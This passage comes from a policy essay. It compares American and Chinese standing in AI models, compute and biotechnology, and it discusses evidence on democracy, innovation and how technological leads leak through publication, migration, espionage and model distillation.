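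On 29 May 2026, Epoch AI published a comparison of the best open-weight models with the best models of any kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test was lenient, because it counted an open model as having caught up if its score was higher in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

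Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. On the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind when it came out.

Epoch says its method may understate the gap, since open models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from how the private tests are run, because testers often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly. If the estimate is even roughly right, though, Epoch's gap of four months becomes seven or eight, close to CAISI's figure.

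The two comparisons cover different groups of models, open ones and Chinese ones. Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen 3.6 Max, and OpenAI and Google have published open ones. For much of 2023 and 2024, Meta, an American company, made the leading open models. This helps explain why Epoch found that open-weight models lagged by an average of only three months between January 2023 and October 2025, while Chinese models trailed by seven months over nearly the same period. In spring 2026 Kimi K2.6 led both groups, scoring slightly higher than Qwen 3.6 Max. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models closed. If they do, open models could fall further behind without China doing so.

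### The latest scores

Measurements from the autumn of 2026 suggest that the gap has stopped shrinking and may be growing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model on cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October. A month earlier, Epoch had found a lag of about seven months on a test of reading furniture-assembly photographs.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes another widely used index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 in June, matched an American model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model scored 60 at the time. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. The gap between the leaders had grown from nine points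 to 18, but Artificial Analysis revised the index in between, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Ahmed thinks the lag could reach nine months.

Delays in China also suggest that the democracies still lead. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, and Moonshot's next one could slip to the middle of 2027, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). They partly blame American measures against copying and new limits on renting chips abroad. But a few late models don't establish a trend, and one strong Chinese release could shorten China's lag again.

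### The gap in compute

The American lead in compute is much larger than the lead in models. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic's text doesn't name the analyst, but the figures match those that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published in December 2025. The figures compare the two companies' planned chips by total processing performance, which measures raw arithmetic speed adjusted for precision but not how well the chips work together in large groups.

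The estimate compares only two companies. Other Chinese firms also make AI chips, and Google and Amazon design their own as well as buying NVIDIA's. But a comparison of the two countries gives a similar result. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, which would put China at 2% of the American total. This presumably counts chips that American companies design, because factories in Taiwan make most of them. China is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year.

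Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, gives a very different impression, warning that China is "just nanoseconds behind" the United States. He wasn't estimating Huawei's output, however. He also wants permission to sell more chips to China, so describing China as a strong rival helps his case, while Anthropic has the opposite commercial interest.

A stronger reason to doubt the 4% figure as a measure of China's position is that Chinese developers don't depend on Huawei. They buy, smuggle and rent American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

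Anthropic also cites a study that puts the American advantage at only about 11 times, even if the United States tightened its restrictions. The two studies may count different things, and none of these ratios is precise, but both put the advantage in available compute at more than tenfold.

The Institute for Progress calculates that a 16-fold advantage alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, roughly twice what Epoch measures. It attributes most of the difference to distillation, which matters to whether the lead can last.

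### Where China is ahead or close

China leads in open-weight models, and its best models have come from several companies. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by the end of April 2026. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model in the world when it came out in June, Kimi K3 outperformed it on cyber tasks in July, and GLM-5.3 topped Epoch's cyber ranking of open models in October. American open models have been weaker. On Epoch's main index, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored slightly below a DeepSeek model from the previous May, though the difference is too small to be certain which is better.

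This depth is fairly new. In November 2025, when CAISI tested another Moonshot model, it noted that more Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier. Gul's (2026) Fortune commentary, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China, where another company can replace one that falls behind.

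Chinese open models are also good enough for a lot of paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's fortune. They are also cheap. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Customers who only need a competent model may therefore choose a cheaper one even when a better one exists.

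They can be dangerous too. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

Worldwide use of these models is harder to measure. According to 80,000 Hours, they are popular everywhere, including in the United States, because anyone can download them for free. Anthropic says businesses still adopt them less than the leading closed models. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, but revenue understates their reach because people who download a model and run it themselves pay its developer nothing.

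ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, equal to more than a quarter of China's population. ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users, but they are spread over most of the world. These numbers don't show which country uses AI more in its factories and offices. Anthropic sees a real risk that China could gain more than the democracies from slightly weaker models by adopting them faster.

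### An American lead

A few American companies hold the democracies' lead in AI models. No model from another democracy has reached the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023. Google DeepMind comes closest to an exception because it is based in London, but it belongs to an American company and Epoch counts it as American.

France's Mistral has been Europe's best-known developer of AI models. In April 2024 its Mixtral 8x22B scored 121.2 on Epoch's index, below the 126.0 of OpenAI's original GPT-4 from March 2023, so Mistral was already more than a year behind. It was prominent among open-weight developers, but by 2026 the models that AISI and CAISI chose to test as the leading open ones were all Chinese.

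Counting the other democracies therefore adds almost nothing to the lead in frontier models, although it made a large difference in published research. These countries matter far more for compute. Besides Taiwan's chip factories, the supply chain depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, and on South Korean and Japanese suppliers of other essential parts. The United States could not keep its lead in compute without these countries, but none of them can currently build a frontier model. An ally that wants one has to buy access from a handful of American companies, which gives those companies a good deal of control over how anyone uses the lead.

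### The position in late November 2026

| Layer | Who leads | Size of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Operating systems, cloud and business software | United States | Large in use outside China, much smaller in capability |
| Frontier AI models | United States | About six to nine months in capability |
| AI models on cyber tasks | United States | About four to seven months in capability, nearer seven by October |
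| Open-weight models | China | Clear in capability, but without a reliable figure in months |
| Compute | United States, with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Roughly 16 times as much available to leading developers, and about 50 times as much produced |
| Everyday use of AI | Unclear | American services reach more people worldwide, while China has very wide use at home |

The independent measurements support Anthropic's claim that the best Chinese models are several months behind. By these measurements, the democracies would have to lengthen their lead by at least a third, and perhaps double it, to reach even the bottom of the 12-to-24-month range that Anthropic hopes to lock in.

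## Do the democracies still lead in biotechnology?

In 1986 the biotechnology industry was about ten years old and mostly American. The term now covers almost any deliberate redesign or industrial use of living things, including for crops, vaccines and factory enzymes. Most of the money is in medicines, and most of the statistics are about them. A new medicine has to go through discovery, tests in people, approval and manufacture, and China's position differs a good deal from one stage to the next.

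The most influential assessment comes from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a group of legislators, former officials, academics and business leaders that the US Congress created in 2021. Its *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) says that the United States has led since the 1970s but is falling behind in key areas, and that without swift action in the next three years it may never recover. Ten months later, the commission's chair and vice chair wrote in *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026) that the United States "is losing".

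### Research, sequencing and synthesis

China's large lead in synthetic biology research is recent. According to the Commission, American researchers published 45% of the world's most-cited papers in the field in 2010 and Chinese researchers 13%. By 2023 the Chinese share was 60% and the American share 7%. The gap between the two countries was much smaller in ASPI's 2023 count for biotechnology as a whole.

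Top biopharmaceutical researchers are more evenly spread across countries than synthetic biology papers are. In *China's Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response*, Ezell, Ostertag and Barbosu (2026) estimate that 30% of the top academic researchers in the field worked in China in 2019–2023, 27% in the United States and 12% in Europe. They wrote the report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that wants more government support for the industry. Endy (2025), a Stanford bioengineer, told a congressional commission that China was at least matching the United States in education, research, entrepreneurship and manufacturing. He thought arguing over which country was first missed the point.

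*A Competitive Analysis of the Biomanufacturing Strategic Landscape and Technology Stack* (Fluegel, 2026) compares the two sides layer by layer. Fluegel wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank with less at stake than the Commission or the industry. Most DNA sequencing uses "short-read" machines, which read DNA in small pieces. The American company Illumina once dominated that market, but China's BGI, with heavy state support, has reached functional parity. BGI bought the American sequencing company Complete Genomics in 2012. American and British firms still lead in the newer "long-read" machines.

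DNA synthesis has gone much the same way. Western firms invented the technology and are developing its next version, while Chinese firms such as GenScript have quickly taken market share. Fluegel expects China to catch up on the newer methods too, and thinks both sides have enough of both capabilities to make biological products.

### Where new drugs come from

China's rise has been fastest in drug discovery. In 2025, 827 new drug candidates from Chinese companies entered human trials for the first time, 47.4% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China to the fore in global pharma's hunt for new drugs* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and its figures come from Pharmcube, a Chinese data company, so an independent count would be useful.

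Other counts are lower but show the same trend. Ezell and colleagues count about 1,250 new drugs from Chinese firms in 2024 and 1,440 from American firms. They put China's share of all drugs in development at 31.1%, which probably understates its current output because it includes projects that began years ago, when China was doing less. Traders Union's *U.S. biotech retains innovation lead as China gains in trials* cites a Georgetown study in which the American share of early development programmes fell from 48% in the 2010s to 37% in 2024.

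China accounts for about half of all clinical work on some of the most promising types of cancer drug. Fierce Biotech's *After 230% deal size explosion, China is no longer the 'bargain basement'* (2026) cites figures from the data firm Evaluate showing that Chinese products make up 48% of clinical projects on bispecific antibodies, which bind to two targets at once. They also appear in 51% of trials of antibody-drug conjugates, which carry a poison directly to tumour cells.

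Large Western drug companies are licensing these molecules, which means they pay for the right to develop and sell them, usually everywhere outside China. Among deals with at least $50 million paid upfront, Chinese companies were the sellers in 5% in 2022 and 42% in the first quarter of 2025, according to NSCEB's *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025). The Commission's staff call this a rise "from near irrelevance to dominance", which somewhat overstates a 42% share in a single quarter. The deals have continued, however. Fidler's *Drugs from China are reshaping biotech. Track the licensing deals here* (2025) reports that AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Bristol Myers Squibb have each committed more than $16 billion to Chinese collaborations since the start of 2025.

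Most of that money is conditional. When Germany's Bayer licensed a cancer drug from Hansoh Pharma this autumn, it agreed to pay $150 million upfront and up to $3.1 billion more if the drug meets certain milestones. Chinese companies signed deals with a headline value of about $137 billion in 2025, but Evaluate counts $5.6 billion in upfront payments. That is roughly 4% of the total, though the two figures come from data firms that include different deals. Most experimental drugs fail, so the sellers will never receive much of the rest.

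Even so, these payments are better evidence of quality than citations, because a company that licenses a useless molecule loses its money. Trade in the other direction is tiny. Yicai Global's *Chinese Drugmakers' Potential In-Licensing Deals to Likely Double to Over USD2 Billion* (2026) puts the potential value of foreign drugs licensed into China this year at just over $2 billion, which is also a headline figure. A bank analyst quoted in BioSpace's *No longer a bargain pool, Chinese biotechs command higher premiums* says good-quality Chinese drugs "still remain limited", so several buyers often bid for the same one.

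### Trials and approved medicines

China now runs more clinical trials than any other country. The World Health Organization's registry listed more than 7,100 Chinese trials in 2024 and about 6,000 American ones. Each trial counts once, whether it is a small hospital study or a large international one.

The United States still narrowly led China in trials of the most innovative drugs in 2025, with 33% of the world total to China's 30%, according to Ezell and colleagues. In 2016, the American share was 45% and China's was about 5%. The other 37% of trials in 2025 were run elsewhere, including in Europe, Japan and South Korea, so the democracies together probably run about twice as many as China.

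The democracies' lead is much larger in medicines already on the market. The United States accounted for 53% of world drug sales in 2023, Europe for 23% and China for 7.5%. These figures seem to measure where medicines are sold, not who invented them, and American prices are unusually high, so the figures overstate the democracies' lead in capability.

Approvals also reflect old work, since a drug typically takes ten to 15 years to get from the laboratory to the pharmacy. Most medicines approved today come from discoveries made in the early 2010s, before China's reforms. NSCEB cites a Morgan Stanley projection that Chinese drugs will account for 35% of American approvals by 2040. That would be a large change, but most approvals would still go to drugs from other countries.

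### How China caught up

The best-documented cause is regulatory reform. Until 2015 a Chinese company could wait more than a year for permission to test a drug in people. The government then cleared the backlog, and in 2018 it introduced "implied approval", which lets a trial begin if the regulator raises no objection within a set period. Approval time has fallen from 501 days to 87, according to Ezell and colleagues.

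Three other changes helped. In 2017 China joined the international body that sets standards for drug testing, which made Chinese results more useful abroad. It redefined an "innovative" drug as one new to the world, rather than just new to China. And from 2019 a company anywhere in China could own a drug without owning a factory, so small firms could concentrate on discovery.

Doctors at Chinese hospitals can also start early trials themselves, with fewer regulatory requirements than a company's trial. A start-up can therefore find out whether its drug seems to work in people sooner and more cheaply than an American competitor, and use the result to attract a buyer. Large numbers of patients make recruitment faster. Foreign companies could use the same system, but multinationals ran only 14.3% of the trials in China in 2024.

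Many of China's life scientists trained abroad. NSCEB says that more than 80% of Chinese students who earn doctorates overseas go home. The Thousand Talents Program, a state recruitment scheme, brought in more than 7,000 people, about 1,400 of them life scientists. Its recruits included company founders and chief scientists. Some of them would presumably have returned anyway, and nobody seems to have measured how much difference the scheme made.

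The Chinese government funds biotechnology, but it is hard to tell how much it spends. NSCEB says Chinese spending on biopharmaceutical research rose 400-fold in a decade, which would mean growth of about 82% every year. Ezell and colleagues compare $110 billion of Chinese government spending on science with $65 billion in the United States, but the American figure covers only "intramural" research, which excludes government grants to universities. ChinaTalk's *A Biotech Strategy Toolkit* gives a much lower Chinese figure, $34.5 billion for science and technology in 2024, and notes that biotechnology's share of that total is difficult to separate out.

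Evidence from individual companies doesn't settle the question. The Commission's staff studied 3SBio, which licensed a cancer drug to Pfizer in 2025 in one of the largest deals ever for a single medicine. They found that 3SBio had received government grants for buildings and equipment, and that one of its subsidiaries had helped set up a provincial investment fund and later received public investment. They concede that official reports don't explicitly link the two events. Hengrui, another leading drugmaker, received $5.8 million in tax incentives in 2023, about a tenth of its government benefits that year, which implies a total of roughly $58 million. By comparison, Bristol Myers Squibb has since agreed to pay Hengrui $600 million upfront in one deal.

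Theft has also contributed. In 2018 a scientist at GlaxoSmithKline's research site in Philadelphia admitted passing company secrets to a Chinese firm, and American courts have dealt with other cases. But some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Ezell and colleagues include the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber in their section on theft, although the charge they quote was making a false statement about his Chinese ties. NSCEB repeats a claim that every innovative American biotechnology firm has a Chinese "shadow" copying it, but says its staff couldn't verify this. Copying can explain cheap imitations better than why Western companies pay for Chinese molecules they don't have themselves.

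### How far to trust the Commission

The figures on trials and deals are reasonably sound, though the staff paper of December 2025 takes many of them from news articles and bank reports. NSCEB's predictions have weaker support. It expects China to steal technology, scale it up, corner the market and then cut off supply. There is a precedent, since China stopped exporting gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, to the United States in late 2024. But NSCEB's example in medicine is openly fictional, a cancer cure that Beijing withholds during a crisis over Taiwan. Its warning that America could never catch up after a Chinese breakthrough is also only an assertion, and China's own rise from a weak position suggests that catching up is quite possible.

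The Commission also wants Congress to spend at least $15 billion over five years, and biotechnology companies would receive much of the benefit. On the day of publication, BIO (2025), the industry's main American lobby group, called for "immediate and bold action". Most of the people repeating the Commission's warning have a stake in it, though that doesn't make the warning wrong.

Few critics deny that China has advanced, but Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that treating biotechnology as a contest with China has made American policy reactive and fragmented, with too much attention to defence and too little to civilian uses. Fluegel is less alarmed than the Commission. He finds that the United States and its partners are strong at every layer of biological manufacturing but that their edge is shrinking, and he thinks China is better placed for future bulk products such as chemicals.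 He also warns that the data are poor, because market share is a weak guide when Chinese firms care more about scale than profit.

Some of the damage to America's lead is self-inflicted. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) reports that the commissioners finished their report before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research funding and pushed out a quarter of the staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American medicines. If the Commission is right about what made America strong, those cuts weaken its lead whatever China does.

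### Western firms and their Chinese contractors

Many Western companies hire contractors to run experiments, test compounds and make drugs. The most important Chinese one is WuXi AppTec, which had 38,000 employees in 2023 and earned about 65% of that year's revenue from American customers.

NSCEB says that 79% of American biopharmaceutical companies "depend on" Chinese contractors. The figure comes from a 2024 BIO survey of 124 companies. According to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026), 79% had at least one contract or product with a Chinese-based or Chinese-owned manufacturer. This is weaker than dependence, since a company with one Chinese contract out of 20 would count.

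The answers about switching are better evidence of dependence. In the same survey, 52% said that moving production of a medicine already on sale could take two to eight years, partly because the FDA has to approve the new factory. American firms have told the Commission that replacing WuXi AppTec's services would take at least eight years. These firms had a reason to give long estimates, because Congress was considering restrictions that would cost them money. But alternative capacity is limited. In a 2026 industry survey, 49% of respondents had trouble finding a contractor with room to grow mammalian cells, which many modern drugs require, up from 39% in 2024.

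The democracies have large contractors of their own, such as Switzerland's Lonza and South Korea's Samsung Biologics, and Western, Japanese, Korean and Indian firms are expanding. China's hold on this stage comes from price, speed and the convenience of having everything in one place. Licensing strengthens that hold, because a Chinese company that licenses out a drug often has it made in China too.

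### The BIOSECURE Act

The main American response so far is the BIOSECURE Act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Earlier drafts named specific Chinese companies. The final text instead requires the White House budget office to publish a list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law In The United States*, 2026). Companies can ask to be removed from the list.

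Federal agencies may not buy equipment or services from a listed company, or sign contracts with anyone who would use that equipment or those services to do the federal work. Similar rules apply to grants and loans. The Act doesn't stop a private firm from using a listed company for work that receives no federal money, and it protects manufacturers' eligibility for Medicare Part B and Medicaid, which are public health insurance programmes.

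None of this is in force yet, and the delay could be long for a field changing this fast. If agencies take all the time allowed, the bans will begin in mid to late 2028, and contracts signed before then could continue until about 2033.

WuXi AppTec's case shows how difficult designation can be. In June 2026 the Pentagon added the company to a separate list of Chinese military companies, which is one route onto the BIOSECURE list. The company sued, and in August a federal court suspended the listing. National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update* reports that the government had cited a 5.32% stake held by a state aviation fund, but that figure was the share of the fund's portfolio invested in WuXi AppTec. The fund's stake in the company was nearer 0.001%. The Pentagon removed the company in November, but it can list it again on better evidence, and the budget office can still add it to the BIOSECURE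 list by another route.

Some customers cancelled contracts within weeks of the June listing, so the threat of restrictions can move business before any ban begins.

On 22 October the Treasury also proposed a ban on American investment in Chinese biotechnology. The ban would exempt licensing deals (Liu, *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*, 2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the proposal as part of an effort to stop American money flowing into sensitive Chinese industries (Select Committee on the CCP, *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains*, 2026). But licensing is one of the largest such flows. American buyers signed Chinese licensing deals worth up to $45.1 billion in 2025. A bill that would screen such deals is still before Congress.

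### AI tools for biology

The democracies are strong in protein design, the part of biotechnology that mattered most to Drexler. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker, an American who designs new proteins by computer, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of natural proteins.

China has capable tools of its own. BioMap, founded by the head of Baidu, has built a biological model with more than 100 billion parameters and calls it the largest of its kind, though size doesn't show that it works better. AstraZeneca signed an agreement in January 2026 to use the AI drug-discovery platform of China's CSPC. Biological models have no equivalent of Epoch's index, so nobody can give the gap in months with much confidence. One case suggests it is short. DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 and at first withheld the code,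 but within about a year both Baidu and ByteDance had published models of the same kind.

### Why this lead is harder to hold

Biotechnology has no bottleneck comparable to the advanced chips that AI needs. NSCEB favours export controls but accepts that the supply chains are "particularly diffuse" and that breakthroughs regularly come from small firms. It therefore recommends narrow controls on specific equipment.

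Laboratory equipment is the closest thing to a bottleneck that the democracies control in biotechnology. A few American companies dominate the market for mass spectrometers, which identify molecules by weight. But researchers use these machines mostly in the early stages of a project, so a country that lost access would have years to find another supplier before its industry suffered much. Chinese contract manufacturing is arguably a stronger bottleneck, but it gives the leverage to China.

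Knowledge is also harder to keep secret in biotechnology than in AI. An AI company can sell access to a model without revealing how it works, but a drug company has to describe its molecule to patent it, and academic biologists publish most of what they find. The largest public genetic databases are in Western countries and mostly open to researchers everywhere, while China strictly controls access to its own. The United States has begun to restrict transfers of genetic data to Chinese organisations. Fluegel doesn't think data limits either side now, but it could become a limit if AI tools come to dominate biological design. In that case the American advantage in compute might also start to matter in biology.

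Much of the work is also shared between countries. A Chinese company may discover a drug using methods its founder learned in Boston, then license it to a German firm that tests it in several countries. It isn't obvious which side leads in such a case. American companies also rely on partners, especially in Germany, Japan and South Korea, at nearly every layer of biological manufacturing, so the remaining lead belongs to the democracies as a group.

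The democracies could keep their advantages in capital, sales and approved medicines for many years. But those advantages wouldn't give them the period Drexler wanted from a lead, when they could do something dangerous and their rivals could not. That period is now probably short or absent in sequencing, synthesis and most drug discovery.

### The position in early December 2026

| Stage | Who leads |
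|---|---|
| Basic research | China in synthetic biology. In biotechnology as a whole, the democracies together were slightly ahead in 2023, and may not be now. |
| Sequencing and synthesis | Near parity in working capability, with Western firms ahead in the newest methods. |
| Drug discovery | China is probably ahead of any other single country in new candidates entering trials. The democracies together are at best slightly ahead. |
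| Clinical trials | China in total number. The United States by three percentage points for the most innovative drugs, and the democracies together by much more. |
| Contract manufacturing | No clear leader. Chinese contractors are cheaper and would take years to replace. |
| Approved medicines | The democracies, by a wide margin that reflects older discoveries. |
| AI tools for biology | The democracies in the best-known methods, probably by less than a year, on thin evidence. |

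## Can the democracies keep a lead?

Drexler gave no argument for expecting the lead to last. The obvious one is that free societies are better at science and engineering, so they will tend to invent new technologies first, even if their rivals copy the earlier ones. If free societies have no such advantage, the lead of 1986 had other causes, such as wealth, and the democracies have to work to keep whatever lead they still have.

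### The argument from open criticism

The best-known versions of this argument date from the 1940s to the 1960s, when scientists had recently seen what Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did to their colleagues. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that science advances when people propose ideas and others try hard to refute them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he wanted the institutions of an "open society" to have the same critical spirit, and expected this to let the sciences flourish. A government that punishes criticism takes longer to correct its mistakes, and Lysenko's hold over Soviet biology is a very clear example.

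In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942) named four unwritten rules that scientists follow. They should judge a claim by impersonal standards, whoever makes it, treat findings as common property, put the truth ahead of personal gain, and subject everything to organised scepticism. The first rule also means that scientific careers should be open to anyone with talent. Democracies profess much the same principle, so Merton expected scientists to have fewer conflicts with society in a democracy than under a regime that sorts people by race or party.

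His claim was modest. He accepted that very different societies had supported science, and kings and tsars had founded many of Europe's scientific academies. He asked which kind of society lets science come closest to its potential, and he called his answer, democracy, a "provisional assumption".

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that openness should make research more productive because it lets scientists coordinate their work without anyone in charge, as each adjusts to what the others have published. If they worked in isolation, he thought, they would soon use up the good problems they already knew about, and progress would stop.

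These are mostly arguments for free inquiry, which isn't the same thing as democracy. An autocracy can leave its engineers alone while controlling the newspapers, and an elected government can cut or politicise its country's research. The arguments also explain discovery better than they explain production.

### What the cross-country studies find

Democracies patent more than autocracies, but they also tend to be richer, which may explain the difference. Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017), in *Does democracy cause innovation?*, tried to isolate the effect of democracy using data on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010. They compared changes in patenting in countries that became more democratic with changes over the same years in countries that didn't. This removes the influence of anything permanent about a country, such as its location. They found that democracy had no direct positive effect on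 the number of patents, their citations by later patents, or their originality.

This result can't rule out an effect that takes several decades, or an indirect one through, say, a freer press. Most of the countries that became democracies in that period were also far from the technological frontier, so their experience is weak evidence about whether the United States would invent less under a dictator.

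Other researchers disagree. In *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, Wang, Feng and colleagues studied 132 countries from 1980 to 2017 and found that democracy increased applications for patents and trademarks. To help separate cause from effect, their method accounted for each country's past record. Trademarks are a poor measure of technology, though, because a company can register a new brand without inventing anything.

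*Democracy's limited impact on innovation* (Ahmed, Khan and colleagues, 2024) replaced patents with a broader index of innovation that includes creative products and online activity, and found no significant link between democracy and innovation in 61 developing countries between 2013 and 2020. But most countries' democracy scores barely change in eight years, so a real effect would have been hard to detect. *Political systems affect innovation* (Commander, Estrin and De Silva, 2022) suggests that democracies innovate more overall but that different political systems produce different kinds of innovation.

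The evidence for academic freedom is stronger. Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues (2024) studied 157 countries from 1900 to 2015 and found that a rise of one standard deviation in academic freedom went with 41% more patent applications and 29% more citations. According to the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024), they checked that general freedom in a society wasn't producing the result, and ruled out the possibility that governments allow more academic freedom when innovation is too low. At least as TUM describes it, the second check doesn't rule out the opposite, that success in innovation makes a country more willing to allow academic freedom.

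China doesn't fit any of these theories well. It has very little academic freedom and files more patent applications than any other country, though many are of low quality. Academic freedom has also been declining elsewhere. The index that Audretsch and colleagues used, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from an average of 0.80 across all countries in 2001 to 0.70 in 2021. According to the University of Luxembourg, they predict that the decline since 2011 will reduce the capacity to innovate by 5–8% in the 25 countries with the strongest science. If they are right, the leading countries are losing some of whatever advantage academic freedom gave them.

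### Facial recognition and the Chinese police

Autocracies may even have an advantage in some technologies. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with facial recognition in China. It combined 9,267 reports of local unrest from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition firms.

Beraja and colleagues first asked whether facial recognition helps the government. Police bought more of it in the quarter after local unrest. To test whether it worked, they used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police can't control. Weather that usually goes with unrest had less effect on unrest where the police had already bought a lot of facial recognition.

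Beraja and colleagues then tested whether the police contracts helped the firms by following each firm before and after its first police contract from a place with above-average recent unrest. Two years after the contract, the firms had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and some of the extra products were for commercial customers. The firms had not been growing unusually fast beforehand. They also did better than firms that won contracts from other government bodies in the same places, such as schools or hospitals. Beraja and colleagues think that access to police data, as well as money, partly explains the increase, because a firm can use what it learns from government data in its other products.

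They also found that these contracts tripled the likelihood that a firm would start exporting, but only about 1% of the firms with such contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021.

Beraja and colleagues counted new products, most of which they regard as small improvements on existing technology. They couldn't tell whether the boom in facial recognition drew people and money away from other kinds of AI. They don't claim that repression is the main source of China's success in AI, and they point out that the American military has stimulated innovation in a similar way. The study shows fairly convincingly that an autocratic government can be a good customer for an advanced technology. But it doesn't compare China with any democracy, so we can't use it to judge which system does better.

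Together, these studies give little reason to expect the democracies to keep their lead without deliberate effort. Free inquiry probably helps, but its effect is too small or too slow to rely on against a large, rich rival that spends heavily.

### How a lead leaks away

The habits that Merton and Polanyi valued also make a lead harder to keep. Merton called secrecy the opposite of science's rule of sharing, but rivals can read the journals as easily as allies can. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, and developers around the world now build on it.

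American officials worried about this in Drexler's day too. In 1982 a US National Academy of Sciences panel examined how the Soviet Union was getting American technology. It concluded that a lot was leaking, but very little through universities and open scientific communication. The panel thought the country would be safer staying ahead through faster research than trying to hide its results. In 1985 the Reagan administration largely agreed and left most basic research unrestricted.

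AI companies have since moved the other way and now publish little about their best models. This probably slows their rivals, but it also stops researchers at one company from building on another's findings, which is the problem Polanyi warned about.

Knowledge also moves with people, and trying to stop them can backfire. In 1950 the US government accused Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, of being a communist, and for five years it refused to let him leave. He then went to China and led its missile programme.

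Estimates of how many Chinese scientists go home today differ widely. The US biotechnology commission puts the figure at more than 80% of those who earn doctorates abroad. But Georgetown University researchers estimated that about 90% of Chinese students who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2000 and 2015 were still in the United States in early 2017. The groups differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the gap. If the Georgetown figure is nearer the truth, the movement of people has been a large net gain for the United States, and driving Chinese researchers away would reduce its lead.

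China also depends less on returning scientists than it once did. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that China's huge supply of home-trained graduates makes it less vulnerable than the United States to changes in migration. He is Anthropic's head of national security and worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, so he has a stake in what he says about export controls, but this point doesn't support his argument about those controls.

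Espionage was a major way Western technology reached the Soviet Union during the Cold War. In 1981 and 1982 a KGB officer passed French intelligence thousands of documents showing that Soviet ministries listed the Western technology they wanted and that the KGB set out to collect it. The Soviet Union still fell behind in computing, because a stolen design doesn't give a country the factories or skilled workers to reproduce it.

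A stolen AI model would be more useful, because the trained parameters are a computer file that works as soon as the thief has enough chips to run it. A single theft could reduce a lead of many months to almost nothing, at least until the next model. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. There is no well-documented case of a government stealing a frontier model's parameters, though such a theft might not become public.

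A developer can distill a rival's model by asking it a very large number of questions, without having to break in. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. In February 2026 it accused three of them (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of collecting more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models. These numbers come from Anthropic, which wants action against the practice, but it also cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" on which Chinese laboratories depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut around building their own training data.

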